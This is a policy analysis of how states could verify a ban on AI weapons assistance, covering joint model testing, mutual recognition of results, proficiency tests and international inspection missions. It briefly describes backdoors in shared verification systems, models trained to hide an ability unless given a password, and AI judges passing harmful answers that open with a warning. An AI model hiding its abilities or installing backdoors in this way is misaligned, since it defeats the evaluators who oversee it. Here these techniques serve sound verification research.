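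Governments that find all this too risky could share testing methods but not models. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November would do this. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals could cooperate on AI safety, and judged common protocols and research on verification less risky than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and nobody has to open a model to agree on them. The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

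Sharing methods can be unsafe because they include elicitation techniques. State A could explain how to calculate uncertainty, write a test plan and mark harmless tasks, while keeping its best prompting techniques secret. State B would then know how a good test works but nothing about Model H, and State A could still apply the method badly.

Joint testing would provide direct evidence of whether Model H complies, and it would lower State B's suspicion much more than State A's own certificate. But visiting testers would see the institute's equipment and the model's answers. Bucknall and colleagues warn that either side could tamper with shared systems or install a backdoor. They suggest developing verification tools openly and paying people to find flaws.

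The two approaches work best in sequence. State A and State B could first agree on how to run and mark a test, using harmless tasks that they publish in full. They could then build a sealed system together and try it on a retired version of Model H, with questions that neither side minds revealing. If the system worked, State B could run its secret questions on the current Model H and receive a pass or a fail. State B's specialists could work directly with the unprotected model on the harmless tasks, where they can safely read every answer.

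State A and State B should run a joint trial on an old model without waiting for a treaty. The trial would commit neither government to anything, and the Trilateral Initiative lost its political support while engineers were still preparing the equipment.

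## Accepting another state's test results

Joint tests take so much staff time that State A and State B could not test every model together, and most members of a ban would have no testers of their own. Governments face the same difficulty with pesticides and aircraft, and they handle it through mutual recognition, in which states accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests.

### Chemicals: accepting the data

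In the 1970s American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals on animals for many manufacturers, had fabricated results. The US government responded with rules on how laboratories must plan, record and archive their studies, known as good laboratory practice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, later adopted its own version. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires members to accept safety data from one another if the laboratory followed the OECD's rules and used its agreed test methods, which now number over 160.

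The receiving country has to accept the study, but it decides for itself what the results mean. After reading the same study, one government can ban a pesticide and another can allow it. According to a 2019 estimate, the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year by avoiding repeated tests.

Governments can trust each other's test results because each has inspectors who visit laboratories and audit individual studies. Since 1989, members' obligation to accept data has applied only to data from countries with such inspectors, according to the Government of Canada. The OECD also checks the inspectors. When a country outside the organisation wants to join the system, the OECD says, three experts evaluate its inspection programme on site. Until it passes, the country must accept other countries' data, but they do not have to accept its data.

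Some OECD members are in the same one-sided position. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* shows that Chile, Iceland and Latvia must accept data from evaluated countries but cannot insist that others accept theirs. Recognition can also be limited to certain subjects. Argentina's covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, but not medicines. An AI agreement could likewise recognise an institute's chemistry tests before its biology tests. Brazil and India belong to the system, but China is not listed.

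Good laboratory practice shows that a laboratory did what it claims to have done, but not that the test answered the right question, so the system also depends on agreed test methods. States have no agreed method for measuring weapons uplift. They would also have trouble accepting data they were not allowed to see, and State A's institute will keep most of its weapons data secret.

### Aircraft: accepting the certificate

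Aviation regulators go further and rely on each other's certification decisions. Under a US-EU agreement in force since 2011, the manufacturer's home regulator examines a new aircraft in detail and certifies it. The other regulator then validates the certificate, concentrating on new features and differences between the two sets of rules.

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency validated the certificate. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Neither regulator fully understood a new control system that could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

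EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a day before the FAA did. It then examined the redesigned system and flew its own tests instead of relying on the FAA's assessment of the repair. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021 with additional conditions. The US-EU agreement on accepting each other's certifications remained in force, though European regulators have examined American designs more closely since.

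Because of the recognition agreement, one regulator's mistake had spread across the Atlantic. A mistake about Model H could spread in the same way if State A's institute relied on the company's own tests and other states relied on the institute. But EASA could ground the aircraft without abandoning the agreement, which probably helped the agreement last.

### Four conditions

Both systems rest on shared methods, checked competence, reciprocity and a right to refuse. AI testing has made a start only on the methods.

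| Condition | Chemical safety data | US and EU aircraft | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Over 160 agreed tests | Closely similar design rules | Guidance on automated tests only |
| Checked competence | Inspectors visit laboratories; experts evaluate the inspectors | Regulators review each other's work | Joint exercises without a pass mark |
| Reciprocity | Evaluated countries accept each other's data | Each validates the other's certificates | No duty to accept anything |
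| Right to refuse | Each country draws its own conclusions | Either side can ground an aircraft at once | Unlimited |

An unlimited right to refuse another state's test results is as much of a problem as no right to refuse, because a state could reject every unwelcome result. A treaty could require a state that refuses a result to give written reasons within a fixed period and take part in a new test.

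### What the institutes have tested together

National institutes have worked on shared testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members have run three joint exercises aimed at improving testing methods, not certifying models.

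In the first joint test, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public questions to the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9%, Britain's was 94.8% and America's was 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how the software picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

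The gap was wider on a reading test, though no team had made an error. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7, partly because the American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model. If a treaty had set a limit of 80, only the American result would have put the model above it.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether two open-weight models behaved as safely in nine other languages as in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers about 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, they disagreed because the AI judge had passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content.

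Reviewers also found that countries' laws differed on what counts as harm. One question meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Institutes testing for weapons uplift could have the same problem if their governments interpret the ban differently, for example on work by the recognised nuclear powers.

The exercise also included computer security tests. The institutes agreed on the prompts for these tests in advance, so they did not have to reconcile results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

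The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of private information and computer security. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the two automatic judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time and were more lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on such a judge would mistake some failures for passes.

In the security tests, British, Australian and EU testers changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that most settings made little difference, while the choice of test made a very large one. One model solved about two-thirds of the tasks in one public set and about a tenth in another. Two institutes that each wrote their own weapons tasks could therefore reach opposite verdicts even if their testing was otherwise perfect. Chance also affected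 the results, since each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others at about half the tasks in the easier set.

The two accounts of this exercise contradict each other on one point. Seah and colleagues report that Model E, one of two anonymous models, did worse when testers made its answers more random, and that Model F did not. UK AISI reports that Model F did worse and Model E did not. This is probably a slip, but it would matter if another state relied on the summary to decide whether a model could stay on sale.

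### No weapons tests, and guidance that leaves them out

None of the three exercises measured help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The second took many of its questions from AILuminate, a public test of AI safety by the industry group MLCommons. MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* lists indiscriminate weapons as one of the test's categories, but the institutes chose questions on privacy, intellectual property and crime. Britain and the United States tested the biological abilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in late 2024, but outside the exercises. The United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise, although the testers used American software for one of the task sets.

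The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul. It covers tests that software marks, and advises testers to set aside 20 to 30% of their questions and not look at them while they improve their prompts. Testers should mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but may adapt the prompts to each model when they want to find the most it can do. They should also check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement and keep complete logs.

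The guidance does not cover controlled trials of human uplift, tests of safeguards, assessments by specialists, AI agents, or how to interpret results. A weapons ban would depend on nearly all of these. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The same article describes a proposal by Canada's institute that testers should publish as much as possible but withhold data on weapons. That is sensible, but the institutes would then know least about each other's weapons tests, which matter most to a ban.

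### Two institutes, two verdicts

Suppose the two states have agreed that Model H breaches the ban if it succeeds at more than 10% of stand-in tasks. Each state's institute tests the model on 40 such tasks. State A's institute records two successes (5%) and passes the model, while State B's institute records seven (17.5%) and fails it.

Each government will suspect the other of bad faith, but the difference could be luck. If nine successes fell at random among the 80 attempts, they would split at least as unevenly as seven to two about 15% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.15). Statisticians usually want that figure below 5% before they call a difference real. This doesn't prove that the institutes agree either, since 40 tasks are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

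Neither institute had enough evidence for its verdict. The 95% confidence interval for State A's result runs from about 0.6% to 17%, and for State B's from about 7% to 33%. Both include the 10% limit. Combining the results gives nine successes in 80, or 11.3%, with an interval from 5% to 20%, which still includes the limit.

Letting the strictest result count would be unfair to honest states as more institutes joined. If a model's true success rate were 5%, one institute with 40 tasks would wrongly fail it about 5% of the time, but at least one of ten such institutes would do so 39% of the time. Letting any pass count would be worse, because a state could try different institutes until one passed its model. A model with a true success rate of 17.5% would get a pass from at least one of ten institutes 80% of the time.

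A better agreement would allow three verdicts. A model would pass if its whole interval lay below the limit, fail if the whole interval lay above it, and otherwise get an inconclusive result. Under this rule, both institutes would have reported Model H as inconclusive, and the two governments would not have had conflicting verdicts to dispute.

If a result is inconclusive, the states should run a larger test whose size they agreed in advance. With 300 tasks, a model with a true rate of 5% would get a clear pass nearly 90% of the time, and one with a true rate of 17.5% would get a clear fail about 95% of the time. Specialists would have to write the tasks, so each state could supply half.

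The institutes should first compare logs, as they did in the 2024 exercise, to confirm that they tested the same version of the model and that no software fault distorted a score. Each should then run the other's tasks, through a sealed test if the tasks are secret. The pattern of results would help show why they disagreed.

| Result after the exchange | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutes score Model H higher on State B's tasks | State B's tasks are easier, or test something different | Specialists decide which tasks better resemble weapons work |
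| State B's institute gets higher scores on both sets | State B's elicitation is better | Use State B's method, since a determined user could find it too |
| No consistent pattern | Chance | Run the larger test |

The agreement also has to say what happens to Model H in the meantime, or State A could benefit from delay. It might let State A keep selling the current version for 60 days but bar it from citing either result. If the larger test is also inconclusive, State A should have to drop the capability claim and rely on safeguards, because the ban requires it to show that the model is safe.

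### Testing the testers

The OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, uses proficiency tests to find out which laboratories it can trust. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same problem to many laboratories and marks their replies against a known answer. Twice a year the OPCW sends out samples that may contain traces of chemicals relevant to the treaty, and each laboratory has 15 days to identify them. One experienced laboratory prepares the samples and another helps to evaluate the answers. A laboratory fails the round if it reports a relevant chemical that wasn't there.

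To become a designated laboratory, which may analyse samples from real inspections, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in its three latest tests. It must keep taking part in the tests to keep the status. Repeated testing makes it much harder to pass by luck. An institute that misjudged one AI model in five would judge all six models in a round correctly about 26% of the time, but would do so in three consecutive rounds less than 2% of the time.

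For AI, the organiser would send models of known ability instead of chemicals. It could take a small open-weight model and train some copies, but not others, on a harmless but difficult subject, such as an obscure plant-breeding technique. It could train another copy to show this ability only when the prompt contained a password, as researchers have already done with other models. The organiser could prove that the ability was there by entering the password, so if an institute missed it, that would show its elicitation was weak.

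Institutes would report a success rate, an uncertainty interval and a verdict for each copy without knowing which was which. Over several rounds, other states could see whether an institute usually scored models lower than its peers did, and allow for that when reading its report on Model H. The tests would be limited because a planted and hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one a large model picked up in ordinary training. They would also show how institutes perform on a harmless subject, not on weapons.

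Proficiency tests measure skill but give little evidence of honesty. State A's institute would do its best in such a test but could still end its evaluation of Model H early. The OPCW reduces this risk by sending control samples along with real ones, so that a laboratory cannot tell which is which. An organiser of AI tests could try the same by giving institutes several models under code names, though testers would probably recognise a leading model by its style and ability.

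### Allies and rivals

Events can reveal the mistakes of chemical and aviation regulators. An unsafe aircraft may crash, for example, and the regulator that certified it then has to answer for the mistake. If State A's institute wrongly passed Model H, nobody might notice for years. Chemical and aviation regulators also mostly judge private companies, while under a weapons ban the government itself may want the wrong test result.

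State B would therefore gain little from a duty to accept State A's passing test results, which are only State A's own certificates backed by a treaty. Doing well in proficiency tests would not make State A more honest. Allies are in a better position because a government caught deceiving them would lose much more than a recognition agreement. But allies can also overlook the same problems, as the 737 MAX showed.

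Rival states have recognised each other's tests in more limited ways. China has an airworthiness agreement with the United States and has long bought Boeing aircraft, but it decides for itself whether they can fly. It grounded the 737 MAX before either Europe or the United States did, and its airlines didn't resume passenger flights on it until January 2023, two years after EASA had cleared it. The OPCW has designated laboratories in China, Russia and the United States after they passed the same tests. It chooses which of its designated laboratories analyse samples from an inspection, so the accused state does not analyse the evidence against itself.

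Even that arrangement does not prevent disputes. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had come from a control sample its own staff had prepared. The laboratories' well-established skill did not settle an argument in which a government had a strong interest in the answer.

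State A and State B could begin recognition by agreeing on methods, proficiency tests and the rule for inconclusive results. State B could also safely accept any finding by State A's institute that a model had failed. A pass for Model O would be fairly safe to accept because State B can repeat the test whenever it likes. For Model H, State B should insist on taking part in the test. Recognition cannot help with Model M while no outsider can test it.

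States without their own testing institute have the most to gain from accepting other states' results. If institutes in two rival states, A and B, both passed Model H, a small State C could rely on the two results together. If only State A, or State A and its allies, had passed the model, State C should wait for a result from a qualified institute with no stake in the outcome.

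## Review by international experts

State C could rely on a mission, in which foreign experts visit a country, check its evidence and write a report. This would give State C a result from people with no stake in State A's success. Governments already accept missions on nuclear safety, disease control, money laundering and weapons.

| Review | Who chooses the experts | What they may see | Is the report public? | What follows a bad one |
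|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safety and security missions | The IAEA, in consultation with the host that invited them | Whatever the host agreed to in advance | Often for safety; rarely in full for security | Recommendations, and a second visit if the host asks |
| World Health Organization joint external evaluations | The WHO, with the host's agreement | The host's self-assessment, officials, laboratories | Normally | Advice and a national plan |
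| Financial Action Task Force mutual evaluations | The task force's secretariat, from other governments' officials | Laws, case records, officials, banks | Yes | Follow-up reports, then possible public listing |
| Biological Weapons Convention peer review visits | The host | The site the host offers | Usually, through a paper by the host | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspections | The OPCW's Director-General | Any suspected site, under managed access | Members receive it; nobody has to publish it | Members can suspend rights or go to the UN |

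The IAEA runs expert advisory missions separately from its inspections of nuclear material. A government might invite one to examine its nuclear regulator or the guards at a power station. Officials can be frank because a critical report has few consequences for them, but a government with something to hide can decline to invite a mission. EU law partly solves this by requiring members to invite foreign experts to review their nuclear regulators at least every ten years. A ban on AI weapons assistance could require such reviews more often.

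In a WHO evaluation, officials score their own country from 1 to 5 on subjects such as disease surveillance, then discuss each score with visiting experts. The United States received high marks in 2016 and later had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. Researchers who compared many countries' scores with how they fared early in the pandemic found little connection. A mission could likewise find State A's institute well staffed and equipped and still be wrong about how State A would behave.

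The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, rates each country's laws and institutions against 40 standards. It separately rates how well the country achieves 11 results that those laws should produce, such as prosecutions and confiscated money. A country that has good laws but does not enforce them therefore does well on the first set of ratings and badly on the second.

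The FATF can put a country that fails to improve on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks warier of dealing with it. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The FATF does this without a treaty or a vote in the UN Security Council. The listing process is less effective against large powers. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not listed the country by the end of 2025.

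Peer review visits under the Biological Weapons Convention are voluntary and have no agreed rules. France held a pilot in 2013. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign specialists to a laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work, but Russia kept repeating the accusation. In a special report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Clarisse Bertherat and colleagues argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient to restrain biological arms racing.

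### Challenge inspections on paper and in practice

A government that requests a challenge inspection must name the site and give its reasons. *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a copy of the rules kept by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the procedure and deadlines. The Director-General picks the team, which cannot include nationals of the requesting or accused state, though the requesting state may name an observer. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It has 36 hours to bring the team to the site, and the two sides may then spend up to 72 hours negotiating the site's boundary. The state must let the inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they land.

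While they wait, inspectors film the exits and can check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. This might stop someone from removing chemical equipment, but an engineer could carry Model M out on a pocket-sized drive, or erase it, long before the four and a half days were up. An AI treaty would have to require the host to freeze its storage and logs as soon as it received notice, and to send the inspectors a fingerprint of the frozen records.

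By July 2025, members had never used challenge inspections or the convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged use, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). OPCW inspectors had still conducted 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by the end of August 2025, according to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026). They had also gone to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and other countries on ad hoc missions over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals.

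OPCW inspectors cannot start an investigation themselves, as the Director-General reminded members in October 2025. A government has to request one, and governments seem to prefer requests that don't formally accuse anyone. As a milder first step, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member ask the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, to clarify a doubt about another member. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the member that raised it can request a special session of all members.

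The case of Syria shows why accusing a state may seem pointless. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection after the April 2018 attack in Douma instead of launching air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, could not have blocked the inspection alone, because that takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the Executive Council. But Russia had already used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation, so a damning report might not have led to any action.

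OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights only in April 2021, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025). After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. By October 2026 members had restored Syria's rights, which the UK government welcomed in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. More than a decade of missions had not produced a complete list of sites, and it took a change of government to open them, as with the Soviet biological programme.

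Missing paperwork could also delay an urgent inspection. In May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not told it where inspectors should enter the country, and it had no record of which radio frequencies inspectors could use in 107. An AI treaty should settle such details when a state joins, including what computers inspectors may bring and how they can send results back.

### What the Alva Myrdal Centre's data show

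The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 specialists and students spent two days analysing this data for lessons about AI. One of the resulting papers, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In treaties between two states, the states' own inspectors did the checking in 95% of cases and international organisations in 4.9%. In treaties with more members, international organisations did it in 47.4% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting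 each other. All ten clauses that protected states' own surveillance, such as satellites, were in two-state treaties.

The figures show which mechanisms negotiators chose, but not whether they worked. The treaties with few members include the Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, so they differ from the others in much more than size. The analysis also counts each mechanism separately, so a treaty with many mechanisms affects the result more than a treaty with one.

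In the second paper, *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their checks were. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the inspectors' independence, how automatically inspections start, provisions on national surveillance and the stages of a weapon's life that the checks cover.

| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
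| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear arms | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear arms | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | US and Soviet land-based missiles | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

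Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand access from each other. They chose the score's weights themselves, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, but readers can change them in an online tool. The score reflects what a treaty provides on paper, so New START ranks second even though Russia stopped allowing inspections under it in 2022.

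The two papers suggest different designs for a ban. A ban needs many members, which favours international inspectors, but pairs of rival states have agreed to the most demanding checks. State A and State B could combine the two approaches by granting each other deeper access within a wider treaty. Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and triggered checks for AI more readily than deep access to systems and training data.

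### A mission to State A

Suppose the members of the ban agree to review one another, and State A's turn comes in June 2027, two months after it filed its declaration. Ten experts have 12 weeks for the review, including three weeks in the country. State A could obstruct them at every step.

1. *Terms of reference.* The treaty's secretariat and State A agree on what the team will examine. State A could insist on leaving out Model M or haggle until the time runs out. Standard terms should apply automatically if the two sides have not agreed within 30 days.
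2. *Team.* The secretariat picks lawyers, testers and weapons specialists from a standing list, excluding nationals of State A and State B. State A could reject every competent tester. The treaty should let it reject people when they join the list, but not after it learns of the mission.
3. *Clearances.* Some evidence is secret, and State A's security service could take months to vet a foreigner. Vetting everyone on the list in advance would help, though no foreigner is likely to see nuclear weapons data. For those subjects the team would need a sealed test.
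4. *Documents.* The team reads the regulator's case files, the institute's logs and the test plan lodged with a third country. State A could withhold files as trade secrets or send far too many. The team should receive a complete index and choose from it.
5. *Repeated tests.* The team checks Model H's fingerprint on servers it picks, then reviews 60 of the institute's 300 recorded attacks on the filters. If the institute had wrongly recorded 15 successful attacks as failures, a random 60 would have a 97% chance of including at least one. The company could tighten its filters just before the visit, so the team should also compare the current filters with the declared version.
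6. *Interviews.* The team picks 12 of the 46 biodefence staff who use Model M and speaks to each alone. If three of the 46 knew of forbidden work, the team would have a 61% chance of picking at least one of them, who would then have to be willing to talk. State A could coach the staff or insist on having an official in the room.
7. *Draft.* The experts mark each claim in the declaration as confirmed, contradicted or not examined. State A could put pressure on them through their home governments, so any expert should be free to add a dissent.
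8. *Reply.* State A has 30 days to correct errors and ask for the removal of secrets unrelated to the ban. It might call every embarrassing fact a secret. A referee from a third country should settle disputed deletions, and State A's reply should appear next to the findings.
9. *Publication.* The secretariat publishes the report on a date fixed in advance and keeps a secret annex for members. If publication required State A's consent, State A could bury the report.

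The "not examined" mark is the main defence against obstruction, because State A could not get a clean report by denying the experts access. State B should worry more about a refusal on the day of the visit than about an exclusion that State A announced when it joined the ban.

The mission would probably confirm State A's claims about its law and Model O, find some fault with Model H's filters and see only the biodefence copy of Model M. State C could use the mission's report to decide whether to let its hospitals buy Model H. State B would still want its own specialists to test the model.

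### Proposals for an international body

Some organisation would have to keep the list of experts, run the missions and publish the reports. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing, with proposed limits from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A small team that used 10^22 operations to specialise a model for weapons work would exceed only the lowest of these limits.

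Scholefield and colleagues propose that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and have the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. National institutes already have testers and some relationships with companies. But the existing network excludes China and has no inspectors, and its members would be judging models made by one another's companies. A small secretariat could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing which institutes test which models, sending out proficiency tests and excluding an institute from cases involving its own country.

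Governments are unlikely to give such a network the power to pause development. Wasil and colleagues point out that even the IAEA cannot punish a violation and can only report it to its members and the Security Council. The United States and China have vetoes there, and their companies build the strongest models. A public list like the FATF's would not need the Council's approval. State C and other buyers could then refuse to license models from a listed country, though they might hesitate if they depended on those models.

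Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation, modelled partly on the OPCW, that would continuously monitor data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. It would automatically send inspectors when it found an unexplained pattern of computing, so no government would have to make an accusation. They argue that states rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful protector.

Automatic triggers would remove a real obstacle, but they would produce false alarms. If the organisation monitored 200 data centres and each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any day, it would have to investigate about 73 false alarms a year. The triggers would also miss a project that used a few dozen chips, or a scientist who asked Model M for help, so an AI ban would still need a procedure that starts with a person's suspicion.

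Recruiting inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At $500,000 each, a staff of 100, about the size of the OPCW's inspectorate, would cost $50 million a year in pay alone. Institutes could instead lend testers to missions for a few weeks, as governments lend officials to the FATF. The testers would still work for their governments, which is a reason to mix nationalities on every team.

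Members would also argue about who judges the findings. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* opposed Russia's bid for a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council because a state that breaks the convention should not decide how to apply it. Experts should therefore publish their technical findings before any political body votes on how to respond.

Two international scientific efforts could help with a more limited part of the work. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research on non-military AI, so Model M is outside the panel's scope, and the panel has no power to carry out inspections. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, also reviews existing research. Either could describe the current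 state of uplift testing, which would stop State A and State B from arguing about it again in every mission, but neither can determine whether State A is keeping its promises.

### Lewis's objection and the replies

James Lewis considers the whole project unrealistic. He says any agreement would require governments to see the same danger, agree that they need to deal with it, and keep the number of participants small. Lewis thinks fear of nuclear war after the Cuban Missile Crisis met the first condition in the 1960s. In August 2026 he saw nothing similar for AI, since China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss its risks seriously. He also warned that China might negotiate mainly to slow American developers, and recalled that in earlier arms talks it proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

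Events since then have partly borne him out. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement from the September summit in Washington, and the two presidents have still published no limits on AI. Washington has at least named the spread of biological weapons to private groups as a shared threat. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) had judged military AI a more promising subject than misuse, partly because of mutual distrust about COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day of the Washington meeting, that if AI companies' reports were correct, the two presidents had to start work on AI and biological weapons at once.

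Wan and colleagues' results support Lewis's doubt about large negotiations, since their highest-scoring treaties had few members. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a counterexample, at least for routine inspections. Two or three leading AI powers could agree on the methods first and then invite others to join, which would satisfy Lewis's third condition but not the first two.

He also repeats the American objection of 2001 that weapons work and peaceful biology use the same equipment. Negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries. As a warning, he cites the 1998 American bombing of a Sudanese medicine factory, which was based on satellite images and soil samples, although the American allegation concerned a nerve agent ingredient, not a biological weapon. The United States mistakenly bombed the factory without inspecting it, so the case also supports letting inspectors in.

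Lewis's last argument is that states avoid biological weapons mainly because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. That reasoning is weaker for terrorists. The exceptions he mentions, a salad bar and a subway car, appear to refer to attacks by religious groups, and the Tokyo subway attack used a chemical agent. He also leaves out Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

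Verification researchers mostly respond to the technical half of his case. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks others could check, now or soon, how much computing a developer uses, roughly where that computing is located and whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. It notes that fewer companies would have to cooperate because chip manufacturing is concentrated. But it expects governments that see such checks as a security risk or as interference to resist them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explicitly set aside whether a treaty is politically possible and ask only what inspections it would need.

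Lewis is probably right that no treaty is close. But his own example of the Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that governments can quickly become willing to agree to one after a shock, and they would then need procedures that somebody had already tried. A voluntary mission requires no agreement between Washington and Beijing. Britain, which already wants independent verification in its G20 pact, could be the first host.
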